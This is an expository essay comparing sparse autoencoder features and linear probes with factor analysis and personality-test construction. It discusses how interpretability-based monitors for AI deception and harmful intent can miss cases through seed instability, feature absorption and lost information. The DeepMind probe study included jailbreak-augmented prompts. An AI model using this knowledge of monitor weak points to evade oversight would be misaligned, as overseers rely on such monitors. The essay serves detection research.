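Sparsity selects among rotations of a dictionary, as simple structure does in factor analysis. Suppose two features are at right angles and each input contains only one of them. An input with the first feature has activations (1, 0). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it with a single entry of 1. A dictionary turned by 45 degrees, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), also rebuilds it perfectly but needs two entries of 0.71. The penalty is 1 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second, so training moves towards the first. In a TopK version with k = 1, the turned dictionary would rebuild the input with a squared error of 0.5.

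This depends on the features sometimes occurring separately. If both were always present at equal strength, every input would be a multiple of (1, 1), and one diagonal direction would reconstruct it with a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones. An SAE trained on text in which lies nearly always come with hesitation would be unlikely to learn a separate direction for lying.

Sparsity also differs from simple structure in where it requires zeros. Simple structure requires them in the loadings, so that each item belongs to one factor, while sparsity requires them in the scores, so that each input contains few features. Requiring sparse scores would be strange for people, since everyone has some level of extraversion. It is more natural for text, because most passages have nothing to do with whales or Supreme Court citations.

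Researchers usually have a language model name the features. It reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, and a second step tests whether the description can be used to tell passages with the feature from passages without it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each description on 100 passages of each kind and got an average score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Cattell's letters were never checked this thoroughly, but a good score shows only that the description fits the feature. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that SAEs and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A sensible control is to run the same labelling on such a network, much as parallel analysis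 compares factors with those from random data.

### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training, and this choice has the same effect as the number of factors in factor analysis. A broad feature in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a large one, which researchers call feature splitting. Choi, Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries on an image model in *Beyond SAEs* (2026). With four times as many directions as activations, their method learned one feature for golden retrievers. With sixteen times as many, it learned six related features, for details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two standard types of SAE kept almost the same broad retriever feature at both sizes, so the amount of splitting also depends on the method.

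Splitting resembles the move from five broad personality scales to 27 narrow ones. Absorption has no good counterpart in factor analysis. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary that has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the specific feature may be active while the general one stays at zero, although both apply. The specific feature can include the general one's contribution, so only one of them needs to be active. A dictionary could also contain a feature for false statements that stays at zero on false reports of test results, because a narrower feature covers them. A monitor that used only the general feature would miss those cases. A factor score has no such gaps, because it adds up the same items for everyone.

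Researchers can study the right dictionary size only on synthetic data, where they know the true directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared dictionaries by pairing their directions and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When they trained dictionaries of 160 directions on data built from 80, the average similarity to the true directions was 0.95. But the similarity between two independent runs was only 0.77, because several learned directions could represent one true direction equally well. When they trained dictionaries of 80 directions on data built from 800, similarity to the true directions fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs to 0.60. In similar experiments with rare and common features, the common ones took up a disproportionate share of the space.

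Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and success on small synthetic problems may not carry over to larger ones. Choi and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were 3,072 of them, but 0.18 when there were 12,288.

### Two runs on the same data

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 directions, on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 directions on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on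 the small model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The threshold is lenient in that a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so the turned factors in the personality example would have counted as the same. But a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions among 768 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

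Some of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A team that trains one SAE and finds no deception feature can't conclude that none exists, since another seed might have produced one.

Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful result on the same small model, with an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. The two results are compatible, because an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below 0.7. They also used a dictionary half the size, read a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Similarity depended heavily on how often a feature was active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. The low similarity of rare features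 matters for safety work because open deception is presumably rare in ordinary training text.

The number of active entries also affects how stable features are across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active entries, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Training on more text raised the share of stable features at 64 and 128 entries but not at 256. Statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, so a team could at least discard doubtful features without training several SAEs.

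The seed only partly resembles rotation in factor analysis. Two rotations fit the correlations exactly equally well and always span the same space, whereas two seeds lead to solutions of roughly equal quality that may span different spaces. To test how close the resemblance is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a close match for each feature in one dictionary. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few lay in between.

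The unstable features lay within a smaller region of the activation space, and that region recurred from seed to seed. Different runs seem to have divided it along different axes, which is very close to a rotation. For these features, a team would do better to compare whole groups than to expect a particular direction to recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features contributed little. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Of the descriptions of unstable features, 38.9% mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. When they pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most, it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Pooling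 requires several training runs, but the resulting dictionary depends less on a single random start.

### What sparsity identifies

A property of a model is identifiable when the data can support only one answer. In the factor model, correlations identify the loadings only up to rotation. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that sparsity can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that each input combines at most k directions, that the SAE rebuilds it without error, and that two different combinations of k directions never give the same activations. If the data also contain enough different combinations, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are identical except for the order and scale of their directions.

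The theorem gives no guarantee for an SAE trained on a language model, because real SAEs do not fully meet its conditions. They rebuild their inputs with some error, and the guarantee uses k times the square of the number of possible combinations of active directions, where k is the number active at once. For 16 directions with three active, that is about 940,000 inputs. For 4,096 with 40 active, it is over 10¹⁹⁰. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues recovered 16 synthetic directions at 0.97 from only 50,000 inputs.

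A stable dictionary also does not guarantee stable scores. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and two entries may be active at once. The activations (2, 1) can then be written as twice the first direction plus the second, or as the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions rebuild the input exactly with two active entries, but only one includes the second feature. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that rebuilds the data just as well but activates different features on some inputs.

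They found the same gap in practice. Two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.813, close to the figure Song and colleagues reported. Yet on a given input, only 39.8% of the features active in either dictionary were active in both. With 40 active features in each, roughly 23 were shared. A deception monitor uses the entry in z as its score, so two monitors with almost the same deception direction could still flag different transcripts.

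Nelson and colleagues also prove that the scores become nearly identifiable when the rebuilding error is small, features occur in varied enough combinations, and directions that are active together are nearly at right angles. In their experiments, letting entries be negative as well as positive raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631. Adding a penalty for the angles between directions lowered it to 0.526, so the theory does not yet translate simply into better training.

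Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a method that solves for the best entries separately for each input, which takes more computation than one pass through an encoder. Across four small models, average agreement between seeds was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for entries. These figures were 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best existing method on each measure. They did not test models with billions of parameters.

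Psychologists had found a similar problem with factor scores long before. Peeters traces it to Edwin Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Charles Spearman, who had proposed a general factor of intelligence, g. Wilson noticed that different sets of scores could serve equally well as g. This remains true even after the analyst has fixed the number of factors and their rotation. A model with p items and m factors has p + m unobserved variables, because each item also has an unexplained part of its own. The p observed answers are too few to determine all of them.

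The four-item example shows how large the effect can be. The best estimate of its anxiety factor from the two anxiety items correlates with the factor at 0.88. Louis Guttman showed that, if ρ is this correlation, two sets of scores that both satisfy the model can correlate with each other as low as

2ρ² − 1

Here that is 0.56. For a more typical questionnaire scale, with ten items that each load at 0.5, it is 0.54. Someone could rank high on one version of the factor and only average on the other, and the answers would fit both versions equally well.

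Psychologists never agreed on how to interpret this. In the 1980s David Bartholomew treated it as ordinary uncertainty about a person's score, to be reported like any other margin of error. In 1996 Michael Maraun objected that many different variables meet the model's definition of the factor, and the model does not specify which one to estimate. Peeters also doubts that Bartholomew's answer resolves the problem, but shows that the problem disappears as the number of observed variables grows without limit. Twenty items loading at 0.8 would already raise the lower bound from 0.56 to 0.95.

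The result assumes that the factors remain few compared with the observed variables. A language model has thousands of activations, but an SAE has even more directions, so it doesn't meet this assumption. It relies on sparsity to compensate, and the low overlap between active sets suggests that current SAEs only partly succeed.

Even if two runs agreed perfectly, the language model might not use the directions in its own computation. Both runs can make the same error, such as splitting a concept that spans several dimensions into the same pieces. On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions, so low agreement is a useful warning sign. High agreement is weaker evidence on a real model, whose activations may not be sparse sums of directions.

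### Whether the neurons are enough

The simplest way to avoid these choices is to use the model's own neurons as the units. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, in which the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the axes there would change what the model computes, which gives researchers a reason to treat the neurons as the right axes. Factor analysis offers no such reason for choosing a rotation. The number of neurons is also fixed, and there is no second training run whose random seed could change the result, so researchers only have to name the neurons.

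The naming once looked very difficult. The best-known problem was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence of such mixing, now blames it mostly on faults in the design of early networks and on weak tools for inspecting them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense, but 99–100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

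Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons that look mixed have often expanded from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

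Shone and Dunlap examined a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. An existing automated description, based only on what activated the neuron, did not mention the name. Some neurons may therefore seem to mix unrelated concepts because their descriptions cover what activates them but not what effect they have.

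In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested whether a model can predict text nearly as well using only a few of its neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, and telling a lie from an honest mistake would need a much finer description.

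In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron were clear, a researcher would therefore have to read more of them in a larger model to cover everything relevant to one token.

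A dictionary might still be worth training if it found things that the neurons do not show. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features for tracing how a model arrives at an output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a layer's feed-forward network with sparse features. Many of their features matched single neurons in both direction and activity. The rest varied with the seed but included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented.

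If this holds for other models, much of a dictionary repeats what the neurons already provide, and most of the variation between seeds is in the features that add something new. A team looking for deception could search the neurons first, which doesn't require training a dictionary. If it found nothing usable, it could train several dictionaries with different seeds and treat a promising feature that appeared in only one of them as a lead to test against labelled cases.

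## What the comparisons of test-building strategies found

Each strategy for building a scale has a sensible argument behind it, so psychologists compared them directly. They built one set of scales by each strategy, using the same items and the same people, then checked how well each set predicted outside criteria in a different group of people. They published more than a dozen such comparisons between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s.

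### Rival scales from one item pool

H. D. Hase and Lewis Goldberg published the best-known comparison in 1967. Their items came from the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), a questionnaire on everyday social behaviour that Harrison Gough had built largely by criterion keying. Goldberg followed it with a longer study in 1972. According to Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2024), this work used 468 CPI items, 13 criteria and just 152 people, 76 for building the scales and 76 for testing them.

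Hase and Goldberg found that keyed, factor-analytic and theory-led scales were about equally valid on average. All of them beat scales made from randomly chosen items, so the tie did not come from every strategy failing. But in 1972 Goldberg found that homogeneous scales, whose items correlate strongly with one another, did better on criteria that were easy to predict, while keyed scales did better on hard ones. Revelle, Dworak and Condon (2020), in *Exploring the persome*, describe the keyed scales' advantage on hard criteria as probable and slight.

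With 76 people in the test group, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a useful difference between two strategies on one criterion could go undetected. Averaging over 13 criteria removes some of this noise, which makes the overall tie fairly believable. The split between easy and hard criteria is less certain because each group contains fewer criteria.

Burisch repeated the comparison in 1978 with 138 students of both sexes. Goldberg had used multiple regression to predict each of a varied set of criteria from all of a strategy's scales together. Burisch instead correlated single scales with peer ratings of 21 traits, which were closer to what the scales were supposed to measure. Despite these changes, the choice of strategy again accounted for very little of the variation in validity. The deductive scales did as well as the others with much less work and far fewer items.

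Ross Broughton ran a similar comparison in *Comparative validity of a prototype scale construction strategy* (1981), using the Adjective Check List, on which people mark the adjectives that describe them. Broughton built eight scales with each of six strategies, one of them random selection, and tested them on 234 fraternity members at a Canadian university. The 21 criteria were peer ratings on eight traits, university grades, and nominations by peers as high or low on qualities such as leadership and likeability. A new "prototype" strategy, which uses the adjectives that people consider the clearest examples of a trait, gave the best results. It did better than the ordinary rational strategy, in which the tester judges which items fit, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the deductive strategy can be improved, but it is one result from a narrow group of young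 men.

Peer ratings may also have hidden real differences between strategies. The reliability of a measure is the correlation it would have with an equivalent version of itself. If two measures correlate at r and have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the things they measure, free of random error, is estimated by

r / √(r₁r₂)

In Revelle's example, people's ratings of their own agreeableness correlate at 0.47 with their peers' ratings. The reliabilities are 0.87 for the self-ratings and 0.45 for the peer ratings, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.47/√(0.87 × 0.45), or 0.75. If the criterion were as noisy as these peer ratings, a real difference of 0.10 between two scales would show up as about 0.07. Burisch asked for more work on measuring criteria. With samples of 76 or 138 people, such work might have taught psychologists more than trying another strategy.

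The finding about short scales has held up better. In 1984 Burisch argued that a short questionnaire might be more valid than a long one, because it bores and tires people less. Thalmayer, Saucier and Eigenhuis (2011), in *Comparative Validity of Brief to Medium-Length Big Five and Big Six Personality Questionnaires*, gave 227 undergraduates several questionnaires and collected their college transcripts and conduct records six to nine months later. Length had little effect on how well the questionnaires predicted those records, even though some versions had as few as 10 items and others about 100.

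The formula for combining items explains most of this. When items correlate with each other at 0.3, a ten-item scale reaches 90% of the highest validity that any number of such items could give, and a twenty-item scale reaches 95%. The rest of Burisch's argument doesn't apply to language models, because reading more activations doesn't make them worse.

### Jackson's challenge

The ties meant that keying did not have the advantage its supporters had claimed. Meehl had defended keying in a 1945 article, *The dynamics of structured personality tests*, which *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) still calls a classic. In 1971 Douglas Jackson reused Meehl's title for an article arguing the opposite.

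Jackson objected that a criterion group differs from its comparison group in many ways besides the property of interest. Keying collects items that reflect any of these differences, along with items that fit by chance. The result is a mixed scale that is hard to interpret and may not work on the next group. Jackson wanted testers to start from a theory of the trait, write items whose content expressed it, keep the items that agreed with one another, and drop those that mainly showed whether someone wanted to look good. Revelle and colleagues count Jackson among the strong advocates of testing scales against outside facts, so the dispute was over whether those facts should also select the items.

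Jackson added a challenge, predicting that people with no training in test construction could quickly write scales at least as valid as the keyed scales of the CPI. Ashton and Goldberg tested this prediction in 1973 with scales written by experts, novices and laymen, and found that the amateurs' scales did about as well as the keyed ones. In 1975 Jackson ran another comparison with untrained writers, and their scales did better than the keyed ones.

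These contests put keying at a disadvantage in two ways. First, Gough had developed the CPI with other groups of people and published it in 1957, so its scales had to transfer to new respondents and new criteria, while the amateurs wrote their scales for these contests. Second, the criteria were peer ratings of familiar traits. An amateur who writes items about being sociable and a roommate who rates sociability share an everyday idea of what "sociable" means. Nobody has a comparable idea of which answers distinguish engineers from other men, which is the kind of problem Strong had used keying for.

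Later evidence gives Jackson some further support. Thalmayer and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison by Grucza and Goldberg, who tested how well a range of questionnaires predicted three kinds of criteria in one Oregon community sample: reports of everyday acts (such as drug use and friendliness), peer descriptions, and measures of mental disorder. Most of the questionnaires did about equally well, and the CPI was one of two that may have trailed. But these were finished questionnaires with different items, so construction strategy is only one possible reason for any difference.

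The success of amateur writers doesn't carry over well to language models. Natarajan and colleagues found that a direction built from one reasonable-looking pair of instructions can do worse than chance. Someone who writes "I like going out" knows roughly how other people will read it, but a researcher who writes a prompt about deception can't know in advance which activations it will change, or whether a real lie changes the same ones.

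### What larger samples changed

Online questionnaires later gave psychologists far more people to study. Revelle and colleagues used two datasets from the same website. The smaller has 4,000 people who answered 135 items, with ten criteria such as smoking, exercise and self-rated health. The larger has 126,884 people, 696 items and 19 criteria, but each person answered only a random selection of the items, so only about 2,700 people answered both items in a typical pair.

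Revelle and colleagues compared four ways of using the 135 items. They scored 70 of them for five broad factors, the Big Five, with 14 items each, and scored all 135 for 27 narrow factors, with five items each. They also entered the 135 items separately into a regression. Finally, they built a keyed scale by adding up the items that correlated most with the criterion. The factor scores also needed labels, because a regression was needed to set how much each factor counted towards smoking or exercise. The comparison is therefore between summarising the items before using the criterion and using the criterion from the start.

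The analysis of the smaller collection used half of the people for fitting and half for testing. Regression on all 135 items was best for eight of the ten criteria and tied with the 27 narrow factors for the other two. The keyed scales came next, and the five broad factors came last. In the larger collection, the keyed scales were instead chosen from all 696 items and did best. Regression on the 135 items was no better than the five broad factors, and sometimes worse.

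Revelle and colleagues then built predictors in the larger collection and applied them to the 4,000 people in the smaller one. They also added a method that keeps all 135 items and weights each by its own correlation with the criterion. The table gives the correlation between prediction and criterion.

| Criterion | Five broad factors | 27 narrow factors | 20 best keyed items | All items, each weighted by its own correlation | Regression on all 135 items |
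|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent's education | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Other parent's education | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Smoking | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Exercise | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Own education | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gender | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The narrow factors and the two keyed methods perform similarly, and all three beat the broad factors on every criterion. Keying and factor analysis therefore still tie, as they did in 1967, but only if the factors are narrow. Saucier and colleagues also found in 2020, in a community sample, that sets of many narrow variables did better than sets of a few broad ones.

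The most surprising results are in the last column. Regression on all the items did best in the smaller collection but failed in the larger one, where it predicted exercise at 0.04. The formula for regression weights, β = R⁻¹r, shows how this can happen. Suppose two items correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.30 with the criterion. Each should get a weight of 0.16. If sampling error changes the two criterion correlations to 0.32 and 0.28, the weights become 0.36 and −0.04. An error of 0.02 is ordinary when 2,700 people have answered a pair of items.

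Few personality items overlap as much as 0.9, but among 135 items many smaller overlaps add up to the same problem. The problem was worse in the larger collection because different correlations came from different people, so the errors in them were not consistent with each other, as they would be if everyone had answered every item. Weighting each item by its own correlation avoids the problem because it doesn't use R. In the example, it would give weights of 0.32 and 0.28.

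### Sample size

The early and later comparisons differ in several ways, so it isn't obvious why their results differ. One possible reason is sample size. With 76 respondents and 468 items, keying selects many items by chance, which may have cancelled whatever it gained by using the criterion. With thousands of respondents, it is easier to tell the good items from those that correlate by chance, and there is enough data to estimate more weights.

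The failed regressions show that a large sample does not guarantee good regression weights. The collection with over 30 times as many people gave much worse weights, because the weights depend on how precisely the data can estimate all the correlations together. The smaller collection had about 2,000 people with complete answers for estimating 135 weights, or roughly 15 people per weight.

A linear probe on 4,096 activations would need about 61,000 independent labelled examples to match that ratio. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a training set more than twice that size, but a team with a few hundred carefully checked lies is closer to Goldberg's position. Researchers can at least record every activation for every example.

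If sample size is the main explanation, a probe should improve steadily relative to other methods as labels are added. With few labels, the difference of means should be hard to beat because it treats each activation separately, as the weighting by single correlations does. A team can also compromise between the two methods, because the direction of the weights in logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty λ becomes very large. The team can choose λ by testing different values on held-out examples.

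The 27 narrow factors helped when labels were scarce because they reduced the number of weights to fit from 135 to 27. Their success is not a reason to expect the same of a dictionary, since a regression on a whole dictionary would have far more weights to fit than one on the activations.

Choosing a few features from the dictionary reduces the number of weights but again risks picking features that match the labels only by chance. With 200 labelled examples and a dictionary of 32,768 features, the size Paulo and Belrose trained on a small model, the best feature would correlate with the labels at roughly 0.3 in that sample even if none were related to them. This assumes the features are independent and not too rarely active. A dictionary should therefore help most when something other than the labels narrows the search, such as readable descriptions of the features. Whoever reads the descriptions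 then chooses features partly by judgement, as in the deductive strategy.

### Breadth of the factors

A broad factor score adds up many items and keeps mainly what they share. Much of the rest of each answer is stable, though psychologists long treated it as noise. Revelle examined nine items on impulsivity that correlate with one another at only 0.11 on average. When the same people answered them again several weeks later, answers to the same item correlated at 0.52. The difference suggests that roughly 40% of the variance in an answer is lasting information about the person that the other items don't share, and a criterion may depend on that information.

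For example, the items that best predict smoking include never spending more than one can afford, trying to follow the rules and rebelling against authority. When Revelle predicted smoking from the five broad factors, none had an absolute weight above 0.10. Among the 27 narrow factors, self-control had a weight of −0.18 and authoritarianism (here, respect for rules and authority) had a weight of −0.16. Broad factors average these differences away or leave them out. Elleman (2020), in *Beyond Traditional Measures of Personality with BISCUIT and BARE*, also found that the breadth of the Big Five limits how well they predict.

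However, part of this advantage comes from coverage, because the 27 narrow scales use all 135 items and the five broad scales use only 70. Seven of the 20 items that best predict exercise are missing from the broad scales, including the top two, which are about hanging around doing nothing and having a slow pace of life. Five broad factors scored from all 135 items might have done somewhat better. These results don't show how much of the gap is due to breadth and how much to the missing items.

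Both parts have counterparts in a dictionary. If breadth is what matters, a weighted combination of narrower features, such as features for false reports of test results, denials under pressure and invented sources, should predict deception better than a single feature labelled "deception", even if that feature's description fits. A larger dictionary would then be more useful for prediction than a small one, at least until the added features become too rare to weight reliably. A probe on the raw activations would have no averaging to undo, since it can weight any part of them that predicts the label.

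Coverage matters because a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Anyone who uses only its features loses whatever it fails to rebuild, just as anyone who used only the broad scales lost the 65 items outside them. A team can measure this loss by fitting one probe to the original activations and another to the rebuilt ones. If the second probe performs much worse, no selection of the autoencoder's features will fully match the first.

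### How predictable the criterion is

Goldberg's 1972 result suggests that the best strategy depends on the criterion. In the transfer table, the 20 keyed items do slightly better than the narrow factors on one parent's education, the hardest criterion to predict, and fall furthest behind on age, the easiest. On the other criteria, the differences are mostly 0.02 or 0.03. This fits Goldberg's pattern only weakly, and the narrow factors also had the advantage of using all 135 items and fitted weights.

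One likely reason for the pattern is that an easy criterion often matches a factor. A peer's rating of sociability depends on the same thing that makes the sociability items correlate, so a homogeneous scale measures it directly. Dropping out of college may depend on money, illness, boredom and many other things that no single factor covers, but a keyed scale can include a few items for each.

Small samples make keying less reliable on hard-to-predict criteria, though, because more of what it finds is then due to chance. Even with 2,000 people in each half of the sample, the correlation between Revelle's 27-factor predictions and one parent's education fell from 0.23 in the fitting half to 0.13 in the other. For self-rated health, which is much easier to predict, it fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. It is therefore a little surprising that keying had an edge on hard-to-predict criteria with 76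 people, and it would be unwise to rely much on that result.

A criterion can also be hard to predict because the items don't cover what matters. Elleman compared 696 ordinary personality items with 425 items about how often people do particular things. He removed any items that simply restated the criterion, then used the same keying method to choose the best items from each pool. For smoking, the correlation rose from 0.29 with the ordinary items to 0.54 with the behavioural ones. For exercise it rose from 0.41 to 0.49, but for stress it fell from 0.52 to 0.35. The difference for smoking was larger than that made by any change of strategy in the transfer table, except abandoning the unstable regression.

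For a language model, the closest equivalent to changing the item pool is to record activations from different layers or tokens, or while the model answers a question. If a probe does poorly, a team should try these changes before concluding that it needs a dictionary, because a dictionary trained on the same uninformative activations has the same limitation.

If the match between criterion and factor is the main explanation, probes and dictionaries should perform about equally on a property that the model represents with one strong direction. Probes should do better when the property is spread over many directions, as Boxo and colleagues found for deception. But language-model tests are often much easier than personality tests. Most correlations in the personality studies are below 0.5, so one method has plenty of room to beat another. The probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on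 part of a test set were almost perfect on the rest of it in nearly every case. When scores are that high, several methods could tie because none has room to improve, so a tie counts as evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter only if the comparison includes harder cases.

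## What the comparisons inside language models found

Researchers have since run similar comparisons on language models, and some chose difficult conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe built on a few readable concepts should be less likely to fit noise than one that weights thousands of raw activations.

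### Probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, on the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they passed these activations through a public SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The SAE probes and the probes they were compared with both used labels. Like Revelle and colleagues' work on personality items, the comparison tested whether it helps to summarise the items before keying to the criterion.

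The researchers compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They simulated a practitioner who picks a method using validation data before applying it to the test data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without them.

With up to 1,024 labelled examples per task, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Having that option slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner now picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average still didn't improve. The researchers also flipped up to half of the labels at random and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again gave no advantage.

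With few labels, the weak point is probably feature selection, because a handful of examples is not enough to pick 16 features reliably out of at least 16,000.

On eight tasks the researchers also changed the test texts, for instance by translating them into French or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression often performed better than the SAE probe on the changed texts. For detecting the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The feature's description referred to mentions of living rooms but not to this difference between languages.

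A 2024 Anthropic study reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes. It used a single dataset and took each feature's highest value across all tokens in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this approach to 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a comparable improvement, a probe that learns which tokens to use, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

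SAEs looked best on sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to mark ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models rejected about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature beat a 128-feature probe, which clearly beat logistic regression. One would hope for this from a feature learned without labels, but the three methods were about equally accurate on the corrected labels as a whole. The feature must therefore have lost on the correctly labelled sentences roughly what it gained on the others. Logistic regression could also identify the labelling errors.

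### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of one task closer to safety monitoring, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They also used Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. They added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless framings that the probes had not been trained on.

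An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite, because it expected a probe with thousands of weights to pick up more accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

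Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap, so part of the problem was that the original SAEs had been trained on too little conversation. The team also fitted an ordinary linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe, too, did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than the one fitted to the original activations. It could use any number of features, so its poor result suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

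SAE features did help the team clean the data by showing that the harmful and harmless sets differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

After this study the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and moved towards other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It based the decision on this study, negative results from other groups, and accumulated problems such as absorption. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said that they might return to the research if someone made progress on its central problems.

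The gap seems smaller for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The SAE features did as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure involving harm, where the features improved some probes, perhaps because they separated deception from other safety-related signals.

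### Whether a perfect dictionary would help

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the DeepMind team's framing of its result. Marks argued that even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into understandable features might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the experiments tested the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, the fault isn't specific to SAEs. A member of the team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a wide gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

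This objection does not apply to DeepMind's probe on rebuilt activations, which was not sparse. That probe's weak performance still counts against those SAEs.

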